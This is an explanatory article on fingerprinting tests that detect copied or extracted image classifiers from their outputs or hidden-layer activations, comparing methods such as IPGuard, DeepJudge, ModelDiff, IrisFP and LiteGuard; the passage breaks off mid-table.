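# Detecting copies of a classifier from its outputs or from its internal activations

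## What a copied classifier is and how a test for copying works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or identify a recording as one of ten spoken words. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using many labelled examples. Training is the main expense, and a copier can avoid much of it in two ways. Someone who obtains the weights, through a leak or by ignoring the terms on which the owner published them, can alter the model slightly and offer it as new. Someone who can only send the model inputs and read its answers can train another model on those answers.

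A test for copying compares the owner's classifier, called the victim model, with the classifier suspected of being a copy, called the suspect model. An output (black-box) test uses only the labels or probabilities that the suspect model returns. An activation (white-box) test compares the values computed inside the hidden layers of the two models. Researchers disagree about how much comparing activations adds to comparing outputs.

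### From an image to a label

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-20, a network designed for CIFAR-10 with twenty layers and about 270,000 weights. Each photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. The first layer slides sixteen small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The next eighteen layers do the same to the maps they receive. Over these layers, the maps shrink from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 and the number of filters per layer rises from 16 to 64.

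These are the hidden layers. Each computing unit in them is a neuron, and the value it produces for a given picture is its activation. One early layer produces 16,384 activations per picture, and one late layer produces 4,096. The network then averages each of the last 64 maps to a single number, and a final layer combines the 64 numbers into ten scores, one per class.

The scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only three classes, and logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, the probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The label is the class with the highest score, here "cat". Each step loses information. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the label is "cat" whether the model gives cat 70% or 99%.

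Suppose someone gradually alters the photograph until the dog's logit exceeds the cat's and the label changes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it, which in practice means moving it across the boundary. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, search for the smallest such change and call the resulting input a boundary point. Many output tests use inputs near the boundary, because two networks trained on the same pictures can agree on ordinary photographs and still have different boundaries.

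### Copies that start from the weights

A derived copy starts from the victim model's own weights. The copier has the complete model and some data of the right kind, and the variants differ in how much of the model the copier then disturbs. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, set out four procedures that later work has kept using:

- Fine-tuning the last layer: the copier continues training but lets only the final layer change, so that every earlier activation stays exactly as it was in the victim model.
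- Fine-tuning all layers: training continues with every weight free to move.
- Retraining the last layer: the copier replaces the final layer's weights with random numbers and trains only that layer.
- Retraining all layers: the copier resets the final layer in the same way and then trains the whole network.

The name of the last procedure is a little misleading, because only the final layer is trained from scratch and all the others start from the stolen weights. *SoK* (Lukas et al., 2021) uses correctly labelled examples for the two fine-tuning procedures and predicted labels for the two retraining procedures. A model can learn almost nothing from its own predictions until its last layer is reset.

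In pruning, the copier deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, which are assumed to matter least, and then fine-tunes the rest to recover accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, deleted 20% of the weights in some copies and 60% in others. Their paper introduced DeepJudge, a toolkit with both output tests and activation tests, and much of the later argument refers back to it. Their CIFAR-10 victim model, a ResNet-20 trained on half of the training photographs, classified 84.8% of images correctly. Fine-tuned, retrained and pruned copies averaged between 79.4% and 82.1%, so the changes lowered accuracy by a few points but left the copies usable.

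Someone who copies a model can go further and transfer it to a new task. Chen and colleagues replaced the last layer of the CIFAR-10 model with a five-class layer and fine-tuned the whole network on photographs of house numbers. The new model's outputs can't be compared with the victim model's, because the victim model chooses among ten kinds of object and the new one among five digits. In 2018, Adi and colleagues had solved the same problem by putting the original output layer back before checking, which requires access to the suspect model's weights.

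*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader kind of copying. A vision model has a backbone, which holds most of the weights and visual knowledge, and a smaller head, which produces the answer. A copier keeps the backbone, attaches a different head and fine-tunes, turning the classifier into a system that draws boxes around objects or outlines them pixel by pixel. Output tests that look for matching labels then have no labels to compare. The paper's own output test, also called UniReFP, converts each kind of answer into a list of the object classes in the picture and compares those lists.

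### Copies that start from answers

Companies commonly sell access to a classifier through an online interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a customer can copy the classifier by sending many inputs, recording the answers, and training a substitute model to reproduce them. This extracted copy contains none of the original classifier's weights. The survey defines fidelity as how closely the substitute matches the original.

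The copier in this case starts with far less. Chen and colleagues assume that the copier may know the victim model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but has neither its weights nor its training data, and receives full probabilities in reply to each query. Their attacks on the CIFAR-10 model used different kinds of queries. One started with 1,000 real test photographs and generated variations on them, another used pictures from a related public collection, and a third built its queries from random noise and needed a very large number of them.

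In distillation, the copier has the stolen model but uses it only as a teacher, training a new network to imitate its answers. Yang and colleagues list this among the ways of modifying a stolen model, but for testing purposes it belongs with extraction, because the new network takes none of its weights from the stolen model.

### Models that are not copies

An independent model is one trained without the victim model's weights or answers. It may still resemble the victim model closely. Chen and colleagues trained two groups of independent models with the victim model's architecture. The first group used the same training photographs as the victim model but a different random starting point, and the second used the half of the training photographs that the victim model was not trained on. On CIFAR-10, the two groups averaged 84.2% and 84.9% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the victim model.

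Agreement between two classifiers on ordinary test images is weak evidence of copying. If they are right on 84.8% and 84.2% of the same images, they must both be right, and so agree, on at least 69% of them, even if they were trained independently. A useful test has to find inputs or internal activations on which copies match the victim model but independent models don't.

An owner can also prepare for theft by planting a watermark in the model before release. Adi and colleagues trained networks to give randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract images, so that an owner could recognize a copy by checking whether it gives the same labels. Fingerprinting, the usual name for tests on an unmodified model, relies instead on peculiarities that the victim model picked up in ordinary training.

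### What a tester may see

Both kinds of test assume that the owner has full access to the victim model and its training data. Access to the suspect model ranges more widely:

- Label: the single winning class.
- Top few labels: the highest-scoring classes in order, without their scores.
- Probabilities: a number for every class, adding up to one.
- Logits: the raw scores from which softmax computes the probabilities.
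- Gradients: how much each output would change with a small change to each part of the input.
- Activations: the values that the neurons in the hidden layers produce for a given input.
- Weights: the trained numbers themselves, with which a tester who knows the architecture can run the model privately and compute everything above.

The entries lower down are generally harder to obtain. In Chen and colleagues' white-box setting, the tester has both the activations and the final probabilities, so an activation test there can always use the outputs too. DeepJudge does not compare the models' weights.

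### The three parts of a test

By 2024 there were more than a dozen fingerprinting methods, each with its own assumptions about data and access. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing all of them into the same three steps: choosing some inputs, summarising the two models' responses to them, and deciding whether the summaries are close enough to indicate copying.

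Testers have used four approaches to choosing inputs. The most common is to construct adversarial examples against the victim model. Another is to draw ordinary examples at random. A third is to pick natural examples that the victim model gets wrong. The reasoning is that separately trained models can agree on correct answers without copying, so a shared mistake is better evidence of it. The fourth is to take one example and generate many slight variations of it.

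The simplest summary is the unprocessed list of responses. Some methods instead record how the response to each input differs from the response to an altered version of that input. Others compute the similarity between every pair of responses, so a hundred inputs give a 100-by-100 table. To decide whether a model is a copy, a tester either measures the distance between the two models' summaries or trains a second classifier to tell copied models from unrelated ones. Both approaches require a collection of unrelated models, without which the tester can't tell what distance would be unusual.

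Godinot and colleagues offer a baseline that is a minimal version of the scheme. The inputs are examples the victim model misclassifies, the summary is the list of labels, and the suspect model counts as stolen if it makes the same mistakes. The parts of different tests are also interchangeable, and recombining those of four published methods gave about a hundred new tests. One older method caught ten percentage points more copies when its adversarial examples started from pictures the victim model misclassifies.

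The scheme came from output tests, but it also describes activation tests. In the activation half of DeepJudge, the tester adjusts an ordinary example until one chosen neuron of the victim model responds more strongly than a threshold derived from that neuron's highest response to any training example. The tester repeats this for other neurons to build the set of inputs. The summary consists of the corresponding neurons' responses to those inputs in the two models, and the decision depends on the distance between those responses.

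### DeepJudge's decision rule

DeepJudge computes up to six distances between a victim model and a suspect model. Two of them require only the models' outputs. The robustness distance is the difference between the two models' accuracy on adversarial examples made against the victim model, and the Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much their output probabilities differ. The other four compare activations, either neuron by neuron or across a whole layer. For each distance, a small value suggests copying.

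Each distance has its own threshold, the value below which it counts as evidence of a copy. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the victim model to a set of independent models and use a one-tailed t-test at the 99% confidence level to compute a lower bound from the results. Then

threshold = factor × lower bound,

with a factor of 0.9 for the two output distances and 0.6 for the four activation distances. They chose both factors by trial. Every available distance that falls at or below its threshold casts a vote, and the suspect model is a copy if more than half of the votes say so.

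Average results for CIFAR-10 from Chen and colleagues, using outputs alone, show the rule at work:

| Suspect model | Robustness distance (threshold 0.816) | Jensen–Shannon distance (threshold 0.537) | Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived copy, 60% of weights pruned | 0.318 | 0.233 | 2 of 2 | copy |
| Extracted copy, from 1,000 photographs | 0.497 | 0.541 | 1 of 2 | not a copy |
| Independent model, same training data | 0.920 | 0.603 | 0 of 2 | not a copy |

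In the middle row, the test failed to detect a copy, though a poor one that classified only 40% of images correctly. The copy missed the second threshold by 0.004, so only one of the two distances voted for copying. A verdict of copying requires more than half the votes, so a tie clears the suspect model. With outputs alone, both distances must therefore agree. With all six distances available, the verdict takes four votes. Four of the six distances come from activations, so they can reach that verdict without the two output distances and have twice their total weight.

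Dividing the threshold of 0.816 by the factor of 0.9 gives a lower bound of about 0.907 for the robustness distance. The independent models averaged 0.920 and 0.926, with standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.030. The bound is within one standard deviation of these averages, so a fair number of individual independent models would probably fall below it. The 99% seems to describe confidence about the average distance, and the factor is what lowers the threshold below the distances of individual models. A smaller factor lowers the threshold further, so the rule accuses fewer innocent models but misses more copies. Chen and colleagues state that false positives rise as the factor falls, but their formula implies the opposite. How often the rule errs in practice depends on whether the independent models used to compute the bound resemble the ones a tester will meet.

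### Scoring a test

Any threshold trades missed copies against false alarms, so researchers usually score a test across all possible thresholds. In an invented example, a test ranks ten copies and twenty independent models by how close they are to the victim model. The closest seven are copies, followed by one independent model, two copies, seventeen independent models, the tenth copy, and the last two independent models.

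As the threshold rises from zero, the test catches 70% of the copies with no false alarms before it reaches the stray independent model. At a slightly higher threshold, it catches 90% of the copies but also flags 5% of the independent models. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of copies caught against the share of independent models flagged as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen copy lies closer to the victim model than a randomly chosen independent model does. Here the copy is closer in 180 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

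The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of copies caught when the threshold flags at most 5% of independent models, which in this case is 90%. This rate can differ greatly from the AUC. Suppose instead that two of the twenty independent models were closer to the victim model than all ten copies, and the other eighteen were farther away. Each copy would still be closer than eighteen of the twenty, so the AUC would again be 0.90. But any threshold that catches even one copy would also flag those two independent models, which are 10% of the twenty, so the detection rate at 5% false alarms would be zero.

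Godinot and colleagues report the detection rate because a false accusation harms the owner who makes it. Chen and colleagues mainly report the AUC, as do Yang and colleagues. Both scores are coarser when there are fewer independent models. Chen and colleagues drew their CIFAR-10 curves from 30 copies and 24 independent models, so a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate allows one false alarm. Yang and colleagues used 120 of each, which allows six.

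## The case that outputs are enough

An owner who suspects copying can often do no more than send the suspect model inputs and read its answers. The argument that this is sufficient runs as follows:

1. Training leaves each classifier with errors and a decision boundary of its own, which the task did not require.
2. A copy inherits many of these peculiarities.
3. An independent model does not share them.
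4. On well-chosen inputs, a model's outputs reveal them.
5. Therefore a tester can tell copies from independent models by their outputs alone.

There is good evidence that the peculiarities exist. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, trained 50 networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting point. All 50 classified between 91% and 92% of the test photographs correctly, as their victim model did. Yet on inputs chosen from near the victim model's boundary, none gave the victim model's label more than 9% of the time. Unrelated models will also make some of the same mistakes, because some photographs are blurred or ambiguous and a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

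Inheritance is most plausible for derived copies, since fine-tuning starts from the victim model's boundary and is unlikely to move it far. For extracted copies, Chen and colleagues argue that the victim model's answers carry information about its boundary, which would make a more faithful copy easier to recognise. But many different boundaries fit the answers to a limited number of pictures, and a copier who trains from scratch may end up with any of them.

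Adversarial examples are known to transfer often, which complicates the claim about independent models. An example transfers when it was made to fool one model but also fools others that were not used to make it. Models trained on the same pictures seem to share some weaknesses.

A hundred queries to a ten-class model may return only a hundred labels, whereas a single hidden layer produces thousands of activations for each picture. Defenders of output tests can reply that the tester knows the victim model completely and can choose all hundred queries so that a copy is most likely to answer differently from other models. That reply is weaker if the suspect model uses different labels or its operator rejects odd-looking queries.

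None of these objections refutes the argument, but together they show that how strong it is depends on how much more often copies agree with the victim model than independent models do, and on which inputs. Most of the work on output tests has gone into finding inputs where this difference is large.

### Points just across the boundary

On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest logit. Random sampling would almost never hit such an input, so Cao and colleagues' method, IPGuard, searches for inputs close by:

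1. Take a training photograph, and let i be the label that the victim model gives it.
2. Choose another label j. The choice that worked best was the class with the lowest logit for that photograph.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to reduce the quantity max(0, Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + max(0, Z_other − Zᵢ). Here Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the logits of the two classes, Z_other is the highest logit among the remaining classes, and k is a margin that the owner sets.
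4. Stop when the quantity reaches zero.

It reaches zero once class j leads class i by at least k and no other class beats i. Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. If i is cat, j is ship and k is 0.5, the first term is 3.5 and the second is zero. The search might end at a picture with logits of 1.5 for ship, 1 for cat and 0.6 for dog, which the victim model classifies as a ship by a margin of only 0.5.

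If the margin k is very small, light fine-tuning can flip the label and the test misses copies, but a large k puts the picture well inside the new class, where independent models begin to agree with the victim model.

The owner stores 100 of these pictures with the victim model's labels, sends them to the suspect model, and computes the share of labels that match. IPGuard needs only labels, and it runs quickly because it doesn't try to keep the change to the photograph small. Finding 100 pictures for the CIFAR-10 model took 38 seconds. A standard attack that looks for the smallest change separated the models about equally well but took five and a half hours.

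On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues compared 15 derived copies with 80 independent models, including models with other architectures and ten classifiers that were not neural networks. The lowest matching rate among the copies was 0.71, and the highest among the independent models was 0.09. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they compared ten copies with ten independent models, and the figures were 0.90 and 0.01. Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.71 would therefore have separated the copies from the independent models on both datasets.

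When Chen and colleagues re-tested IPGuard in 2021, they got much worse results than Cao and colleagues had. It missed pruned copies and copies in which every layer had changed. A plausible reason is that Chen and colleagues' copies had been altered more, which also moves the decision boundary more. Their CIFAR-10 copies lost several points of accuracy, while Cao and colleagues' copies kept nearly all of the victim model's accuracy or even gained a little.

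Cao and colleagues did not test IPGuard on extracted copies. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) tested an early version on them in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*. Extracted copies gave the expected label on 17.6% of IPGuard's points, and independent models did so on 16.3%. The AUC was 0.63, not far above chance. Points near the decision boundary are specific to the victim model, but IPGuard's search does not select for points that its copies share.

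### Examples that transfer only to copies

Lukas and colleagues put that requirement into the search itself. They call an adversarial example conferrable if it transfers from the victim model to its copies but not to independent models. To find such examples, the owner first trains 18 copies on the victim model's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. An input x with target label t then gets the score

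Confer(x, t) = Transfer(copies, x, t) × (1 − Transfer(independent models, x, t)),

where Transfer is the share of models in the group that give x the label t. If 17 of the 18 copies and 3 of the 18 independent models answer t, the score is 0.944 × 0.833, or about 0.79. The owner keeps only examples that score at least 0.95. With groups of 18 this is a strict rule, because a single exception in either group lowers the score to 0.944. Every copy has to answer t, and no independent model may.

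Shares of models change in jumps, so a step-by-step search can't follow them directly and uses each group's average probabilities instead. The search starts from an ordinary photograph and changes it, within a fixed limit, to raise the combined score for some class, move the victim model's prediction away from the original one, and keep the copies' predictions close to the victim model's. At test time, the owner counts how often the suspect model gives the expected label, so this method too needs only labels.

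This method separates copies from independent models far better than IPGuard does. Lukas and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0 on ten unseen CIFAR-10 copies and independent models. Ten is a small sample, however, and other results in the same paper are less clear-cut. With the tightest limit on how far a photograph could change, unseen copies gave the expected label 85% of the time and unseen independent models 42%. With the loosest limit, the figures were 98% and 75%. Scores were nearly perfect on the 36 models used to build the examples, but the examples were partly overfitted to those models. An owner who sets a threshold from them alone would therefore underestimate how often an independent model gives the expected labels.

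A match rate of 42% is also high, since random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. At a slightly looser limit, independent models matched more than half the time. Lukas and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of the examples turn one class into a similar one, such as a cat into a dog, which is the mistake any model is most likely to make. Models trained on the same photographs also tend to share weaknesses. The premise that independent models don't share the victim model's peculiarities is therefore not strictly true. But well-trained copies still match about 30 percentage points more often than independent models, which is enough for a test if the threshold is set correctly. Lukas and colleagues set theirs at 75% for the looser limit.

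The method takes a lot of computation because the owner must train 36 extra models before querying the suspect model. A copier can also remove the fingerprint by training the copy on adversarial examples.

### DeepJudge's two output distances

DeepJudge, a toolkit by Chen and colleagues, chooses inputs more simply. The owner picks test photographs that the victim model classifies with high confidence, on the theory that well-learned examples reveal more of what is distinctive about the model. The owner then uses standard attacks to turn these photographs into adversarial examples, runs both models on all of them, and compares the results.

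With T as the set of adversarial examples, the formula for the robustness distance (RobD) is:

Rob(f, T) = (number of examples in T that f labels correctly) / |T|

RobD = |Rob(suspect, T) − Rob(victim, T)|

Here |T| is the number of examples, and the correct label is that of the original photograph. The victim model's accuracy on these examples is close to zero by construction, so RobD is roughly the suspect model's accuracy. If a suspect model gets 30 of 100 right, RobD is about 0.30.

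RobD needs only labels, but it uses less of the information in them than a matching rate does, because it records whether the suspect model is wrong, not whether it makes the same mistake as the victim model. A model that labels the altered cat a frog counts as just as close to the victim as one that gives the victim's answer, "dog". RobD will therefore produce false positives for unrelated models that adversarial examples fool easily and false negatives for copies that have learned to resist them.

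The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) needs the full list of probabilities. For each input, let p be the victim model's probabilities, r the suspect model's, and q their average, class by class. Then

JSD = average over T of ½ [K(p, q) + K(r, q)], with K(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. Comparing each list with the average of the two makes the result symmetric and keeps it finite when one model gives a class zero probability.

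If the victim model answers (0.9, 0.1) on a two-class problem and the suspect model answers (0.8, 0.2), the average is (0.85, 0.15). The two divergences are about 0.0109 and 0.0090, so the distance, which is half their sum, is about 0.010. If the suspect model instead answers (0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.55, 0.45), the divergences are about 0.293 and 0.258, and the distance is about 0.275. With natural logarithms, the distance is at most ln 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when each model is certain of a different class.

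In the first comparison, the labels agree but JSD still shows a small difference, so a tester can use probabilities to distinguish models even where every label matches. Chen and colleagues consider JSD especially suited to extracted copies, because these copies are trained on the victim model's probabilities and so learn to reproduce the numbers that JSD compares. In their experiments, the two distances completely separated derived copies from independent models, but results for extracted copies were more mixed.

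### Ordinary pictures and shared mistakes

Adversarial examples have two practical drawbacks. Making them usually requires the victim model's gradients, and a suspect model's operator can make them less effective by compressing or otherwise processing input images. Several methods avoid both problems by using unaltered photographs, and most of these methods choose photographs that the victim model misclassifies.

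Godinot and colleagues describe two such methods in their comparison of fingerprinting schemes. One is sample correlation (SAC), which Guan, Liang and He proposed in 2022. The tester sends misclassified training pictures to the victim model and the suspect model, tabulates how similar each model's outputs are to one another, and compares the two tables. If the victim model gives nearly the same output for a badly lit frog and a brown bird, a copy should too. SAC uses probabilities because with labels alone, each table entry could only record "same" or "different".

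More queries don't always help a method of this kind. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, SAC got worse as the number of pictures rose from 100 to 400. They suspect that similarities between outputs grow with more pictures whether or not the suspect model is a copy, which shrinks the gap between copies and non-copies.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer's benign-input fingerprints, from 2023, use the mutual information between the two models' labels, which measures how much knowing the victim model's label for a picture helps predict the suspect model's. Swapping label names therefore doesn't hide a copy. If a copier makes the model answer "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, fewer labels match, but each model's label still predicts the other's just as well as before. According to Godinot and colleagues, the method reaches its advertised performance with about 100 queries, while another method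 in their comparison, which builds many variations of each picture, needs between 1,000 and 128,000.

Godinot and colleagues give a proof for their own baseline, which looks for repeated mistakes and needs only labels. In the version they analyse, the tester sends one randomly chosen misclassified picture and decides from the label returned.

An exact copy always gives the same label, so the test never misses one. For any other suspect model, let δ be the share of all pictures on which the two models disagree, α the victim model's accuracy and α′ the suspect model's. One query clears the suspect model with a probability of at least

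(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

The proof starts from the pictures on which the models disagree. If the victim model is right on one of these, the suspect model must be wrong, which happens on at most 1 − α′ of all pictures. So on at least δ − (1 − α′) of all pictures, the models disagree and the victim model is wrong. The victim model is wrong on 1 − α of all pictures, and dividing δ − (1 − α′) by 1 − α gives the bound.

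Suppose both models are 95% accurate and disagree on 8% of pictures. The bound is then (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.05, or 0.6, so a picture that the victim model gets wrong has at least a 60% chance of clearing the suspect model. That is at least seven times the chance for a random picture, which is only 8% because both models are right on most pictures.

A 40% chance of a false accusation is still far too high, so the tester repeats the query with new pictures and takes a majority vote. With 100 independently drawn pictures and a 40% chance of a match on each, the chance that more than half match is below 2%. This works only because 40% is less than half. If an independent model shared 60% of the victim model's mistakes, more queries would make a false accusation more likely.

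The guarantee depends only on the two models' accuracies and how often they disagree, and it applies to every suspect model that isn't identical to the victim model. A fine-tuned copy that is 95% accurate and disagrees with the victim model on 8% of pictures therefore falls under the same bound as an independent model with those figures, and one query will also clear the copy at least 60% of the time. The bound doesn't show whether modified copies share more mistakes with the victim model than independent models do. That has to be tested by experiment. In Godinot and colleagues' benchmarks, the baseline did about as well as the best of the far more elaborate methods they re-tested.

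The bound also gets weaker as models become less accurate. For two models with accuracies of about 85%, like those Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it gives no information unless they disagree on more than 15% of pictures. But a very accurate victim model leaves the owner few mistakes to choose from.

### When the two models have different labels

Matching labels is useless if a copier has turned an animal classifier into a flower classifier. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2021) avoids this problem by comparing each model's outputs only with that same model's other outputs.

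The tester pairs each ordinary picture with an adversarial version of it, then measures the distance between a single model's outputs for the two. A distance near zero means the outputs are nearly the same, and a large distance means the alteration changed the model's response. The list of these distances describes the model. Its length depends only on the number of pairs, so the tester can compare the lists of two models even if their labels are entirely different.

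An example in the paper uses three pairs. The distances are (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) for the first model, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for the second and (0.1, 0.9, 0.8) for the third. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The first and second models score 0.998, and the first and third score 0.635. To set the threshold, the tester computes the same score for several models known to be unrelated and takes the highest.

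Any competent model would give similar distances between its outputs for two ordinary pictures, such as two cats or a cat and a dog. ModelDiff therefore searches for alterations that change the victim model's output a lot, and in different ways from one picture to the next. It needs the suspect model's full output, because labels alone would show only whether two outputs match, not how far apart they are.

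Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs of related models, starting from two networks trained on ImageNet and adapted to recognise flowers or dog breeds. For each pair, they built 71 comparison pairs by swapping in an unrelated model, and counted a success only if the related pair scored higher than all 71. ModelDiff succeeded on 132 of the 144 pairs (91.7%). The successes included every model adapted to a new task, even when the copier had later pruned or compressed it.

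They also tried a simple activation test, comparing the two models' last convolutional layers on ordinary pictures. It succeeded on 120 pairs but could not compare models with different architectures. This is some evidence that outputs can do as well as activations, though activation tests can do better than comparing one layer on ordinary pictures.

All 12 copies that ModelDiff missed were networks of a different architecture from the victim model, trained on its outputs. ModelDiff caught no copies of this kind. Li and colleagues remark that stealing a model in this way is almost equivalent to retraining it, with the victim model serving only to label the data. If that is right, the premise about inheritance fails for such copies, and choosing better pairs would not fix the method. But conferrable examples did transfer to extracted copies, including ones with other architectures. Some peculiarities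 therefore seem to survive extraction, though the tester has to look for them deliberately.

The method is at least feasible outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues collected 35 models from about 20,000 Android apps and compared them with a popular public model. The scores agreed with the origins suggested by the models' file names. But file names are weak evidence of ancestry, so the study gives only weak support for the method's accuracy.

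### Learning which inputs separate copies

Two methods from March 2026, like conferrable examples, use sample copies and independent models to choose their test inputs. One of them, *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), starts by looking for a point near the place where the borders of all the classes meet, whereas IPGuard looks for one near the border between two classes.

At such a point the victim model gives one class more than an equal share of the probability and divides the rest evenly. With ten classes and a bias of 0.2, the chosen class gets 0.30 and each of the others about 0.078. The chosen class therefore leads every other class by about 0.22, although the point is close to every border. A point close to a single border might have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so a small shift would flip its label. The aim is an input that is still specific to the victim model but whose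 label is harder to flip.

The tester then makes small changes to each of these inputs to produce a group of five, to which the victim model gives varied labels. An independent model tends to give all five inputs in a group the same label, so it is unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern. The owner tries the groups on nine sample copies and nine independent models, and keeps those that separate the two sets best. Each group has its own threshold for the matching rate, set the same number of standard deviations from the copies' average as from the independent models' average. The suspect model counts as a copy if enough groups reach their thresholds. The procedure uses 200 queries and needs only labels.

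Geng and colleagues ran a larger evaluation than most. For each victim model, they made 120 copies, 20 for each of six kinds of modification, and compared them with 120 independent models from six architectures. With a ResNet-18 victim model on CIFAR-10, IrisFP had an AUC of 0.893. The best competitor scored 0.799, and IPGuard, which had perfectly separated copies from independent models in its own 2021 tests, scored 0.675. Across five image datasets and three architectures, IrisFP's scores ranged from 0.854 to 0.963. Increasing the number of queries from 20 to 200 raised one of these scores from 0.838 to 0.963, and increasing it to 800 added almost nothing.

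One competitor in that comparison has the same name as Godinot and colleagues' shared-mistakes baseline, but it builds adversarial examples from misclassified pictures, whereas the baseline sends the misclassified pictures themselves. IrisFP's lead over that competitor therefore doesn't show that IrisFP beats the simple baseline.

On CIFAR-10, the points near where the borders meet scored only 0.691 on their own, barely more than IPGuard. Selecting the best of them raised the score to 0.748. Combining selection with grouping and one common threshold raised it to 0.812, and individual thresholds raised it to the full 0.893. Most of the gain therefore came after the first search, much of it from knowing how sample copies and independent models behave. The sample copies were made with three of the six kinds of modification in the test. A copy made in a way unlike any of the samples may be harder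 to catch.

*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also learns the decision rule. Each of 100 inputs has its own small verifier, which multiplies every number in the suspect model's output by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a confidence between 0 and 1. Training adjusts each input and its verifier's weights together until the confidence is high for copies and low for independent models. The tester then compares the average of the 100 confidences with a threshold. LiteGuard needs the model's full output rather than just a label. It also works for models that predict a quantity or generate data, because the output doesn't have to be a list of class probabilities.

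Learned rules of this kind usually require many sample models. An earlier method, MetaV, trains all its inputs together with a single large verifier, and it tends to memorise the samples when there are few of them. LiteGuard trains each input separately with its own verifier. For pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and 100 classes, that means adjusting about 3,200 numbers at a time, whereas training 100 inputs jointly would mean adjusting more than 300,000, not counting the verifier. LiteGuard also gets more samples with little extra computation by saving snapshots of each model during training. In the main experiments, the owner trained only one independent model besides the victim model, and snapshots of the two provided varied samples.

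Yang and colleagues tested LiteGuard on 91 copies, including the victim model itself, and 100 independent models. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.845 for the best competitor and 0.676 for MetaV. Its AUC was 0.996 on fine-tuned copies, 0.955 on pruned ones and 0.786 on distilled ones, where an older method did slightly better with 0.816. IrisFP reached 0.927 on distilled copies of its own CIFAR-100 model using labels alone, so having the full probabilities evidently doesn't guarantee a better test. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the victim models and copies were different. IrisFP's sample copies also included distilled ones, while LiteGuard used only the victim model and its snapshots.

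## The case for comparing internal activations

A tester who can see a suspect model's hidden layers can compare thousands of activations for each picture, as well as the output probabilities. Chen and colleagues base the activation half of DeepJudge on three claims. First, hidden layers hold finer-grained information than outputs do. Second, early layers, which respond to simple features of the input, change little when someone fine-tunes or retrains a copy. Third, a copier can't change how every hidden neuron behaves without more or less training the model again, which would defeat the purpose of stealing it.

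It is hard to dispute that a network's hidden layers carry at least as much information as its outputs, since the network computes its outputs from them. Hidden layers can also be compared when outputs can't, for example after a copier replaces a ten-class final layer with a five-class one. But the extra activation values help detect copies only if copies and independent models differ on them.

The contested claim is that internal activations are hard for a copier to change. Chen and colleagues argue that a network has so many spare weights that it can easily memorise new answers to a set of test inputs, whereas the behaviour of all its hidden neurons on such inputs is much harder to shift. Their evidence is a single fine-tuning attack, which pushed two of the four activation distances past their thresholds and left the copy 71.9% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the victim model. But a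 copier can change the activations at almost every position by reordering the neurons, with no training. Nor does a copier need to shift all the activations to evade DeepJudge. It needs four of six votes for a verdict of copying, so a copier who has already defeated the two output distances has to defeat only one of the four activation distances.

### Four distances between activations

DeepJudge compares each neuron in the victim model with the neuron at the same position in the same layer of the suspect model. Let φᵢ(x) be the activation of the victim model's neuron i for input x, φ̂ᵢ(x) the activation of the suspect model's neuron i for the same input, and T the set of test inputs.

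The neuron output distance (NOD) is the average gap between the two activations:

NODᵢ = (1/|T|) Σₓ |φᵢ(x) − φ̂ᵢ(x)|

The neuron activation distance (NAD) ignores the size of the activations and records only whether each neuron is on or off. S(v) is 1 if v exceeds a cut-off chosen in advance, and 0 otherwise:

NADᵢ = (1/|T|) Σₓ |S(φᵢ(x)) − S(φ̂ᵢ(x))|

The layer output distance (LOD) treats a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point and measures the straight-line distance between the two models' points:

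LOD = (1/|T|) Σₓ √( Σᵢ (φᵢ(x) − φ̂ᵢ(x))² )

The layer activation distance (LAD) is the average NAD of the N neurons in a layer:

LAD = (1/N) Σᵢ NADᵢ

In this invented example, the layer has three neurons, the tester uses two inputs, and the cut-off is 1:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
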